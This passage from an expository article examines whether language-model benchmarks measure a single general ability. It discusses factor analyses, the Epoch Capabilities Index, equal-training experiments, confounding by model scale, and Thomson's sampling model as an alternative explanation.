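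The contrast with people is probably smaller than 0.73 against 0.45 or 0.50 suggests. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests were unusually reliable, with a median reliability of 0.97, and that all of them used text. A fairer comparison is with the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence scales, which correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 in people. The test manual puts the reliability of the Wechsler subtests at 0.88, but Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic. Correcting for measurement error would then raise the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.74 for people and to 0.75 for language models, so scores on verbal tests may correlate nearly as strongly in people as in language models.

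Ilić and Gignac had two main reservations about their result. First, the tests were narrow. None measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and the researchers considered their reasoning tests acceptable at best. Nine of the 12 tests also came from a single benchmark, MMLU, which makes high correlations less surprising. Second, the factor might reflect achievement rather than intelligence. A test of intelligence needs problems new to the test-taker, and it is hard to be sure anything is new to a model trained on a large part of the internet. For this reason they called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open what kind of ability it is. If it is achievement, the factor might mostly measure how much each model has absorbed from training material that all the models share.

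### Broader sets of benchmarks

Later studies have used more varied tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. These included graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, programming, instruction following and command-line tasks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

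To decide how many factors to keep, they used parallel analysis, which compares the data with random numbers and keeps only factors stronger than chance would produce. The result is not decisive, because parallel analysis had also indicated one factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, where a single factor then fitted poorly.

Haznitrama and colleagues interpret the factor as a sign that current benchmarks are redundant, and they built three new tests from neuropsychology to look for abilities that the usual benchmarks miss. Models' average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. The exception was one version of a test of completing visual patterns, which showed the puzzles as images and correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. This version may measure an ability outside the general factor, but with ten models the 95% interval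 for the correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) has the widest collection, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks, including tests of long documents, images, web search and safety. Developers and leaderboards had published only 23% of the possible scores, so the researchers estimated the rest. In the completed table, all 133 benchmarks loaded on the first component with the same sign. The estimation could have produced this uniformity, so they also checked the published scores alone, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the first component. This supports the view that there is one general ability, because it is hard to find a benchmark on which generally stronger models do worse.

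However, when Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the published scores and tried to recover them, two components predicted the scores better than one, and better than three or more. The second component had long-document and coding benchmarks at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked above the much newer GPT-5.5 on it, so it did not correspond to overall strength. Three-quarters of the table of scores was empty, which may have left too little data to estimate a third component, so the drop in accuracy after two does not show that only two abilities exist.

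### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If models differ mainly in one ability, it makes sense to measure that ability directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt, and Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test. It also accounts for differences in difficulty between benchmarks, because it doesn't assume that scores rise linearly with ability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, and Epoch has since changed how it does the fitting. Each AI model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

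expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

This is the item response formula from earlier with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items. The slope determines how quickly scores rise when capability is close to difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, the exponent is −0.21 × 4.6 = −0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML, it is −0.08 × 4.6 = −0.37, which gives 59%.

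Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the published scores. Its current procedure is Bayesian. It starts from very broad assumptions about capabilities and difficulties, then works out which combinations of values are plausible given the scores. This yields a best estimate and a range for each model. Two models can be compared without having taken the same benchmarks, as long as enough other models link them. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for guessing and similar effects. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

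The index combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Any one benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. For a model with an ECI of 170, the formula would predict a score of over 99% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI could therefore hardly distinguish that model from a still stronger one.

The formula gives each model only one capability, so fitting it cannot show that there is only one. Even if coding and mathematics were unrelated, the procedure would still give every model a number. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. The relevant evidence is how well the number predicts scores. In their original data, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, it accounted for an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. They had used these same scores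 to estimate the capabilities, so the figures somewhat overstate how well the number predicts scores.

A better test is whether the combined capability score predicts something that was not used to compute it. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. A few single benchmarks did better than the combined score, but each of those results covered at most 13 models. *Messier* (2026) collects results from AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), and a one-trait scale fitted to its individual tasks had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI across 74 models.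 Spearman would have expected this, since different sets of tests should lead to much the same general factor if there is one. Still, the two scales put about 18% of pairs of models in opposite orders.

Some errors in the ECI's predictions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. For Google's Gemini models, the reverse was true. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies train for different things. Epoch now also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, so a model can have, for example, 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, these indices keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities. An advocate of one general ability can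 accept such differences, provided they are small compared with the differences in general capability.

### Giving every model the same preparation

If the benchmarks measure one general ability, the differences between their rankings need another explanation. Measurement error accounts for some of the differences, and unequal preparation may account for others. Some developers train their models on material that closely resembles a particular benchmark, and those models then do better on it than their general ability would suggest.

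Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this by giving every model the same training before each benchmark. They used 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that came with training questions. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, going through the training questions five times. They tried three learning rates (how much the model changes at each step) and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. They then tested each of the resulting 1,464 models on the benchmark it was trained for.

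| Measure | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Kendall's τ, all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Mean τ, same category | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Mean τ, different categories | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Variance on the first principal component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

(The second and third rows average the published category results over all pairs of benchmarks.)

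Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Before the training, two benchmarks disagreed on the order of about 24% of pairs of models, and afterwards on 12%. Benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, medicine or commonsense reasoning, had agreed slightly better than benchmarks in different categories, but this gap shrank from 0.07 to about 0.02. So at least some of the apparent differences between abilities in the released models may come from how much the models had practised each kind of task. A follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA closer together with a method that needs no training questions.

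To check whether the training itself had made the models alike, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the original models predicted ordinary text, with no questions or answers involved. The text was written in 2025, after all the models had been released. Among base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training, with a mean τ of 0.78. So the later rankings reflect something already present in the models before that training. For models with instruction training, the mean τ was only 0.51, which the researchers attribute to such training making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

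A more serious problem with using these results as evidence of a single ability is that giving models the same training reduces real differences between them. If one model knows more medicine than another because its developer used more medical texts, giving both the same medical training narrows that gap. Zhang and colleagues say that they are measuring a model's potential, and that people should still test models as released to find out what they can do now. The choice of benchmarks may also have slightly strengthened the appearance of a single ability, because the researchers dropped six for anomalies, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve with training. Finally, scale may be the main remaining difference between models once their preparation is equal. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the first component rose with the amount of computation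 used in their original training.

### From a general factor to a general cause

The evidence for a general factor is strong, but whether a general ability causes it is a separate question. A factor can be just a summary of the fact that models with high scores on some benchmarks tend to have high scores on others. This is enough to justify an index or to predict a missing score. A factor can also stand for a mechanism, some property that varies from one model to another and raises all the scores together. To say that the benchmarks measure one general ability is to claim that such a property exists.

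Correlations across models describe how models differ, not how any one model works, so they cannot establish that the benchmarks measure one general ability. Newer laptops, for example, tend to have faster processors, more memory and sharper screens than older ones. Scores for these three features would produce a general factor across laptops, even though the features depend on separate parts. The general factor across language models could similarly arise because some developers spend more on everything.

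A general factor can arise even without a shared outside cause of this kind. In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues showed how, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. In their mutualism model, a person has many separate abilities that help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, for example, and following arguments is a way to learn new words. Ability i has a level xᵢ, a growth rate aᵢ and a limit Kᵢ that it would reach by itself. Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability j. Its growth is

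dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ.

The first part is ordinary growth that slows down near the limit, and the second adds the help from the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

When two abilities help each other equally, by an amount m, solving the two equations gives their levels as x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²) and x₂ = (K₂ + mK₁)/(1 − m²). Each level depends on both limits, K₁ and K₂. If the limits are uncorrelated across people and have equal variance, the correlation between the levels is 2m/(1 + m²). With m = 0.5 this is 0.80, even though the model contains no general ability.

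With more abilities, much weaker help is enough. If each of 12 abilities helps every other one by just 0.074, and the limits are again uncorrelated, all 66 correlations are 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found. A factor analysis would then yield a single general factor that fits perfectly. In Godfrey Thomson's older sampling model, tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small components, which can also produce a general factor without a general ability.

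Mutualism is at least plausible for language models. A model that understands sentences better during training can learn more facts from the same text, and those facts can help it understand later text. Mutualism also fits the finding that benchmarks' labels don't predict how closely they agree, since abilities that all help one another to a similar degree will correlate to a similar degree.

Improving one ability would have different effects under the two explanations. In the example with 12 abilities, raising one ability's limit by 1 point raises that ability by 1.30 points and each of the others by 0.37, as long as all of them can still grow. If a single mechanism were responsible, strengthening it would raise all the scores in proportion to their loadings, while practice that improved only what is specific to one test would leave the other scores unchanged. Both explanations can produce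 exactly the same correlations, so telling them apart takes experiments that change a model.

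## The view that distinct abilities are hidden by differences in scale

On one view, reasoning, knowledge and comprehension are separate abilities, and benchmarks rank models alike because the models differ mainly in scale, meaning their size and the amount of computation and data used to train them. Developers also try to improve every ability at once, so newer models tend to be better at everything. In a sample that mixes small old models with large new ones, almost any two tests will therefore rank the models alike, even if the abilities they measure are unrelated.

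*What a Correlation Can Tell You (and What It Doesn't)*, a set of notes for psychology students, gives the example that children with bigger feet read better. The likely cause is age, since kindergarteners have small feet and mostly can't read, while sixth-graders have bigger feet and read at a sixth-grade level. Among children born in the same month, one would expect shoe size to be almost unrelated to reading ability.

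### How a common cause produces agreement

Suppose that a model's scores on two tests, A and B, each have two parts. The part s comes from the model's scale and date and is the same for both tests. The parts a and b are the model's particular strengths at each test:

A = s + a
B = s + b.

Assume that s, a and b are independent of one another, so that a model's strength at one test carries no information about its strength at the other. The only thing the two scores share is s, so their covariance is Var(s). The variance of A is Var(s) + Var(a), and B has the same variance if a and b vary equally. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

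r = Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(a)).

If s has a standard deviation of 3 and the particular strengths have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation r is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.90. Anyone who saw only the scores might conclude that the two tests measure the same thing. If we include only models of similar scale, so that the standard deviation of s falls to 0.5, r falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.20, although the tests and the abilities have not changed.

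Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Epoch AI warns that it could affect its own correlation matrix, because Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks might not rank models from such a short period in the same order. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that MATH and MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning puzzles, correlate at about 0.5 across 4,576 models but negatively within a selected group of 188, largely because that group has a different mix of model sizes.

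Differences in scale can also hide the effect of a benchmark's label. Suppose half the variance of each particular strength is common to all tests with the same label, such as "reasoning", and half is unique to the test. Two tests with different labels then share only s, while two with the same label also share the part common to that label.

| Standard deviation of s | Correlation, same label | Correlation, different labels | Difference |
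|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The labels would be very informative among models of similar scale, even though they would seem to matter very little in the mixed sample, where the difference is only 0.05.

Scale hides distinct abilities so well in the example only because s dominates the scores. In Epoch's data, benchmarks from different categories had a median correlation of 0.68, which leaves 32% of the variance for everything other than s. For the gap between same-label and different-label pairs to be as small as in the mixed sample above, the labels could account for only about a sixth of that 32%. The rest would be measurement error and peculiarities of single tests. So at a correlation of 0.68, scale could hide distinct abilities from Desai and colleagues' comparison only if models differed fairly little in them.

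### Removing the common cause

If s is something that researchers can measure, they can remove its effect. They predict A from s with a straight line, do the same for B, and correlate what is left over. The result is the partial correlation, which they can also compute directly from the three ordinary correlations:

r_AB·s = (r_AB − r_As × r_Bs) / √((1 − r_As²)(1 − r_Bs²)).

In the example with standard deviations of 3 and 1, each test correlates with s at 3/√10, or 0.949. The product of these two correlations is 0.90, which equals r_AB, so the numerator and the partial correlation are both 0. In the sample with similar scales, each test correlates with s at 0.447, the product is 0.20, and the partial correlation is again 0. Both results are correct, because the particular strengths are unrelated in both samples.

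In practice, the partial correlation is not always zero. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, tested 2,196 people in the west of Scotland, who were about 30, 50 or 69 years old. Everyone took a ten-minute test of verbal and numerical reasoning and did a reaction task, in which they pressed whichever of four buttons matched a digit on a screen. Quicker people did better on the reasoning test, with correlations between reaction time and test score of −0.44, −0.47 and −0.53 in the three age groups. In the pooled groups, the correlation was −0.58, stronger than in any single group, because older people were slower and scored lower. Partialling out age weakened it to −0.49.

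Age therefore exaggerated the relationship between speed and reasoning but did not create it. Differences in scale could likewise exaggerate the agreement between AI benchmarks, or they could create it, as age creates the correlation between foot size and reading ability.

### How much the models differ

Samples of language models vary far more in scale than samples of people vary in anything comparable. The largest open model in the study by Desai and colleagues has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that the computation used to train leading models has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017.

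Models are also less independent of one another than people in a psychological study are. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes them as an engineered sequence in which developers design each model to improve on earlier ones. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal testing. If a company holds back a model because it is good at programming but poor at mathematics, the public sample loses a model that would have lowered the correlations.

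Among the 19 models in Krakauer's data with scores on five benchmarks, a straight-line trend over release date accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond, with the other three benchmarks in between. For comparison, the averages Der and Deary published imply that age group accounted for about 14% of the variance in their participants' reasoning scores and 41% in reaction times.

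If release date were all that two benchmarks had in common, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with release date. For Krakauer's benchmarks, this product lies between 0.47 and 0.72. The actual correlations averaged more than 0.8, and Krakauer found that they remained high after removing the trend. Release date can explain a large part of the agreement but not all of it. We would expect this if scale also matters, since companies release large and small models at the same time.

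Krakauer also suggests that the benchmarks agreed most closely when developers all relied mainly on making models bigger, and performance rose evenly across tasks. For eight models released in this period, between March 2023 and March 2024, the average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90. It was 0.43 for models released from September 2024 on, when some developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. This later group included only four models, so the drop may be due to chance.

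### Three factors in early language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this question, did find separate abilities. It analyzed published HELM results for 29 models on 27 tasks. The models, which included GPT-3, were released between 2020 and early 2023 and had between 0.41 billion and 530 billion parameters. Correlations between tasks averaged 0.56 and were generally highest between tasks that the first author, a cognitive scientist, had judged to require the same ability.

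Burnell and colleagues found that three factors best balanced fit against simplicity, together accounting for 82% of the variance. They named the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, after the tasks with the highest loadings on each. The comprehension tasks included answering questions about stories and summarizing news articles. The language modelling tasks involved predicting the next word in ordinary text, and the reasoning tasks involved mathematics problems and abstract patterns.

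The three factors correlated with one another and with the logarithm of model size (0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling). The last column below gives the partial correlations calculated from these correlations.

| Pair of factors | Correlation | Partial correlation, holding log model size constant |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
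| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Reasoning and language modelling | 0.22 | −0.04 |

On these figures, size accounts for at least half of each correlation, much as the scale explanation predicts. But with only 29 models, each partial correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.4.

Another result suggests separate abilities. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). This would be odd if a single ability lay behind both factors. But the study compared existing models rather than running an experiment, and the instruction-trained models differed from the others in other ways.

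The three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.70, and its root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is 0 for a perfect fit, was 0.26. According to Kearns, social scientists usually want a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.10. The final model in Ilić and Gignac's study reached 0.984 and 0.089. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit from such a small sample. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and found three factors very similar to the original ones.

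The individual scores raise a further doubt about the reasoning factor. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while the next-best model scored 1.04 and most of the others were below zero. These two models account for nearly 80% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor mostly separates them from the other 27. It may reflect a distinct ability to reason, or only that some tasks were too hard for almost every model of the time.

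### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Google's Gemini 3, contrasts two worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a developer has to do completely unrelated work to improve each of many abilities. Developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things.

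The post points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The contingent world fits the equations above if s is the total effort a developer puts into a model. AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo, which played go better than any human and could do nothing else, resembles the contingent world. Early large language models resemble the other, since they learned only to predict the next word of web text yet overtook specialized systems on many language tasks.

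To look for separate abilities, the author ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, keeping benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second had high positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or does simulated office work. Its largest negative weights were on tests of video and visual understanding and on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

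A colleague recognized this pattern as a description of Anthropic's Claude. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component is not another measure of overall strength.

The author sees this as some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and other agentic work, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. But the author considers the evidence weak, because the component was only slightly larger than the same analysis finds in random numbers, and it mostly reflects the priorities of one company.

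The author suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialized training data, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries, might be stronger evidence. They would have less reason to spend on it if improving one ability improved everything. This is also inconclusive, because training on specialized tasks may turn out to help with many others. A more direct test would be to check whether the first component correlates with scores on a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for. However, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which could bias the choice of benchmark.

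If abilities are distinct and improve together only because developers invest in all of them, future models can keep improving at everything only while developers can afford the data and computation for each ability separately.

### Scale as the route to a general ability

Those who believe in a general ability have a good reply to this argument, because the derivation doesn't depend on what s represents. If we call s "general ability" instead of "scale", every number stays the same, including the partial correlation of zero. Increasing a model's scale may simply be how its general ability grows.

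The way developers train language models makes this plausible. In the first and largest stage of training, the whole model learns to predict the next word in a huge variety of text, and developers don't set aside separate parameters for reasoning and knowledge. As Kearns notes, this text records people arguing, doing mathematics and recalling facts, so a model that gets better at predicting it also gets better at modelling the results of these activities.

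If scale raises scores by improving a general ability, holding scale constant also removes the effect of that ability. For example, children's vocabulary and arithmetic both improve with age, partly, perhaps, because a general mental development helps with both. Partialling out age would remove the effect of that development, just as it removes the accidental link between foot size and reading, so the result can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

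Ruan and colleagues, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), provide some support for a close link between scale and capability. They reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three principal components, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variance. They then modelled each component as rising linearly with the logarithm of training computation, with a separate line for each family of models. The components predicted performance well on harder tasks that had not been used to derive them. The separate lines allow one family to gain more than another from the same computation, so scale need not completely determine a model's capabilities.

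Kearns argues instead that a factor which mostly tracks model size is a stand-in for a design choice and should not count as a capability. Kearns reports that a statistical model that separates size from capability fits better and no longer has a dominant factor.

But parameter count alone explains only a small part of the agreement between tests in the largest of these studies. Kearns reports that it accounted for 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. The tests' average loading on that factor was 0.81, so if size affects scores through that factor, it would by itself produce an average correlation of about 0.25 × 0.81², or 0.16. The actual average was 0.73. Scale as a whole may explain more, because parameter count leaves out the amount of training data.

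To see what holding scale constant could establish, suppose that s is a general ability with one part that scale determines and another part, h, that varies among models of the same scale. Among such models, the correlation between two tests would be

r = Var(h) / (Var(h) + Var(a)).

A value well above zero would mean that the models have something in common besides scale, though h could be better training data or more skilled developers rather than a single ability. A value near zero would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that there is no general ability or that there is one that depends entirely on scale.

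## The view that the tests are too alike or wrongly labelled

The rankings may also agree because of how the tests are designed or labelled. Benchmarks with different names may require much the same mix of skills. They may share a format and a way of scoring. Or people may have grouped them under labels that don't match what they measure. Any one of these explanations could be right even if the other two are wrong.

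### What the items require

Ilić and Gignac quote an elementary mathematics question from MMLU about a process that removes contaminant from a tank of water at a rate proportional to the amount left. The process removes 20% in the first minute, and the task is to estimate how long it takes to remove 98%. Each minute leaves 80% of the remaining contaminant, so the answer is the t for which 0.8^t = 0.02. That is about 17.5 minutes, and the nearest option is 18. Overlooking the word "proportional" and subtracting 20 percentage points every minute gives 4.9 minutes, which is close to the wrong option of 5.

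In a GSM8K problem from the same paper, a family has 180 children, with five boys for every seven girls, and the boys share $3,900. There are 75 boys, so each gets $52.

MedQA takes its questions from medical board exams, which test both doctors' professional knowledge and their ability to make clinical decisions. Here is an invented example in this style: a man who has taken the blood thinner warfarin for years develops nosebleeds and bruises five days after starting the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection. The test-taker must identify the most likely cause.

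| Item | Label | Reading | Facts | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (water tank) | Knowledge | 98% removed means 2% left, and the rate depends on what is left | A proportional rate removes the same fraction every minute | Set up and solve 0.8^t = 0.02 |
| MedQA style (nosebleeds) | Knowledge | Pick out the two drugs and the timing | The antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin | More warfarin stays in the blood, so he bleeds more easily |
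| GSM8K (boys' money) | Reasoning | Only the boys share the money, and the ratio is boys to girls | What a ratio of 5 to 7 means | 180 × 5/12 = 75, then 3,900/75 = 52 |

All three items need reading, facts and inference, although the medical question depends mostly on a fact and the GSM8K problem mostly on the steps. A wrong answer doesn't show which was missing. Desai and colleagues label OpenbookQA "knowledge", but *Beyond Metrics* (2024) describes its questions as requiring multi-step reasoning, common knowledge and rich text comprehension. Burnell and colleagues suggest that abilities correlate because complex tasks need several of them at once.

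However, a shared requirement makes two rankings agree only if models differ in how well they meet it. If every model in a sample can read the question about the boys' money, reading doesn't affect the order. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* describes the language understanding and reasoning in its knowledge questions as "light", and these demands may be too light to affect how strong models rank. The smallest models in Desai and colleagues' sample are more likely to have trouble with them.

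Tests with similar content don't always correlate strongly either. Ilić and Gignac built two of their tests entirely from MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, one to measure quantitative reasoning and the other mathematical accomplishment. Both used the same four-option format, but their correlation was only 0.35, the lowest of all 66 pairs. The quantitative reasoning test correlated more strongly, at 0.68, with a test of health knowledge. Given their reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.87, the two mathematics tests could have correlated at up to about 0.80, so measurement error explains only part of the low correlation.

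### Agreement without a general ability

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show how much agreement overlapping requirements can produce by themselves. A boy's score on a test was the total of a throw. For a second test, some of the dice stayed on the table and new ones replaced the rest, so the two totals had some dice in common. If the tests use n₁ and n₂ dice and share c of them, their correlation is

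r = c / √(n₁n₂).

Two of Thomson's tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, which gives 5/√420, or 0.24.

Thomson designed ten such tests from 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted in only one test, and none of the other 36 counted in more than five, so the tests had no general factor. Even so, their expected correlations differed from those of ten tests with a true general factor by an average of only 0.016. Thomson and some students then threw all 145 dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys. The results met the criterion that Spearman was using to detect a general factor. Thomson concluded only that the correlations left open whether general ability exists.

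Thomson had arranged the overlaps deliberately. In a later version of the model, chance decides which elements a test draws on. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the calculation. Suppose that there are N independent elements and that two tests draw at random on fractions p₁ and p₂ of them. The tests then use about p₁N and p₂N elements and share about p₁p₂N, so

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

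If there are 1,000 elements and both fractions are 0.7, each test uses about 700 elements and the two tests share about 490. The correlation is 490/700, or 0.7, even though there is no general ability. For a language model, an element might be the meaning of a word, a fact about a drug or a rule for handling ratios.

The formula is the product of √p₁ and √p₂, so a set of such tests looks just like one with a single general factor on which each test has a loading of √p. *Measuring mental capacity* compares Thomson's model with Spearman's and concludes that the two are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the mind works.

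Thomson's model also shows how tests could fail to separate two distinct abilities. Suppose half of the elements belong to reasoning and half to knowledge, and all are independent, so an AI model's strength in one area doesn't predict its strength in the other. Each test draws on a share of the elements that fit its label and a share of those that don't.

| Share of matching elements | Share of other elements | Correlation, same label | Correlation, different labels | Difference |
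|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

With shares of 0.9 and 0.5, the difference is 0.11, the same as in Epoch AI's data. With shares of 0.8 and 0.6, each test still depends most on the ability it is labelled with, but the difference is only 0.03. So unrelated abilities could produce something close to Desai and colleagues' result if each test measured enough of a mix of them.

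Tredoux objects that Thomson's model already includes the general ability it is supposed to replace. An element that can help with any test is itself a piece of general ability, so Thomson has only divided general ability into small parts. Tredoux also points out that chance alone doesn't produce the pattern, because something about each test has to determine the fraction of elements it draws on. Both points are fair, but independent elements still differ from a single ability, since an AI model could gain one without the others. Their independence is doubtful for language models, though, because a larger model trained on more text probably acquires many elements together, which would push correlations above √(p₁p₂).

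Since correlations can't settle the matter, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking at the pattern of expected scores. If scores depended only on one general factor and noise, the expected scores of all models would lie on a straight line in a space with one dimension for each test. If they depended on thousands of elements, the expected scores could lie anywhere in that space. Researchers can run a language model on the same test many times to average out some of the noise, which is hard to do with people. But the check wouldn't work if each test also measured something stable that the others didn't, because this would also move the expected scores off the line.

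### Shared formats and scoring rules

Two tests can also agree because of how models have to answer and how researchers score the answers, even if the items require entirely different abilities. Suppose a model's scores are A = a + f and B = b + f, where a and b are unrelated abilities and f is skill at the common format, such as replying with a single letter. This is the same algebra as for scale, with f in place of s. If a, b and f vary equally across models, the correlation is 0.5.

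Scoring rules can have the same effect. Desai and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer on questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions they used from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its score therefore depends heavily on how cautious it is. Another test with dangerous-sounding questions and the same rule would lower its score too.

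A shared format could explain high agreement between benchmarks more easily than it could explain why pairs with the same label agree no more than pairs with different labels. Eight of the 13 reasoning and knowledge benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' main analysis are multiple-choice, four with each label. Both benchmarks are multiple-choice in 12 of the 38 pairs that share a label (32%) and in 16 of the 40 that don't (40%). If sharing the multiple-choice format raised a pair's correlation by 0.2, this imbalance would hide a difference of less than 0.02 between same-label and different-label pairs. Desai and colleagues did find signs that format affects agreement, but mostly from benchmarks that use another language model as a judge, and none of these 13 does.

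### One benchmark under several labels

The remaining argument is that the benchmarks may measure different things but be wrongly labelled. HellaSwag is the clearest case. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the model has to choose what happens next. Desai and colleagues label the benchmark "reasoning", and Ilić and Gignac classify it as fluid reasoning. Burnell and colleagues put it under domain knowledge in their list of tasks but call it a commonsense reasoning task in their text, and in their analysis it loads on the comprehension factor.

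| Benchmark | Desai and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues' annotation | Factor with the highest loading in Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Reasoning | Domain knowledge | Comprehension |
| OpenbookQA | Knowledge | Commonsense reasoning | Comprehension |
| NaturalQuestions | Knowledge | Comprehension | Comprehension |
| TruthfulQA | Knowledge | Domain knowledge | Reasoning |
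| MMLU | Knowledge | Mixed | Reasoning |

Ilić and Gignac did not use OpenbookQA, NaturalQuestions or TruthfulQA, but they divided MMLU's questions among all four abilities they hoped to measure.

Some of these labels conflict without either being wrong, because the same name can refer to two rather different tests. NaturalQuestions, for example, consists of questions that people typed into Google, and it comes in two versions. Burnell and colleagues describe the version that supplies a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, so "comprehension" is a reasonable label. Without the passage, the model has to recall the answer, and "knowledge" fits better.

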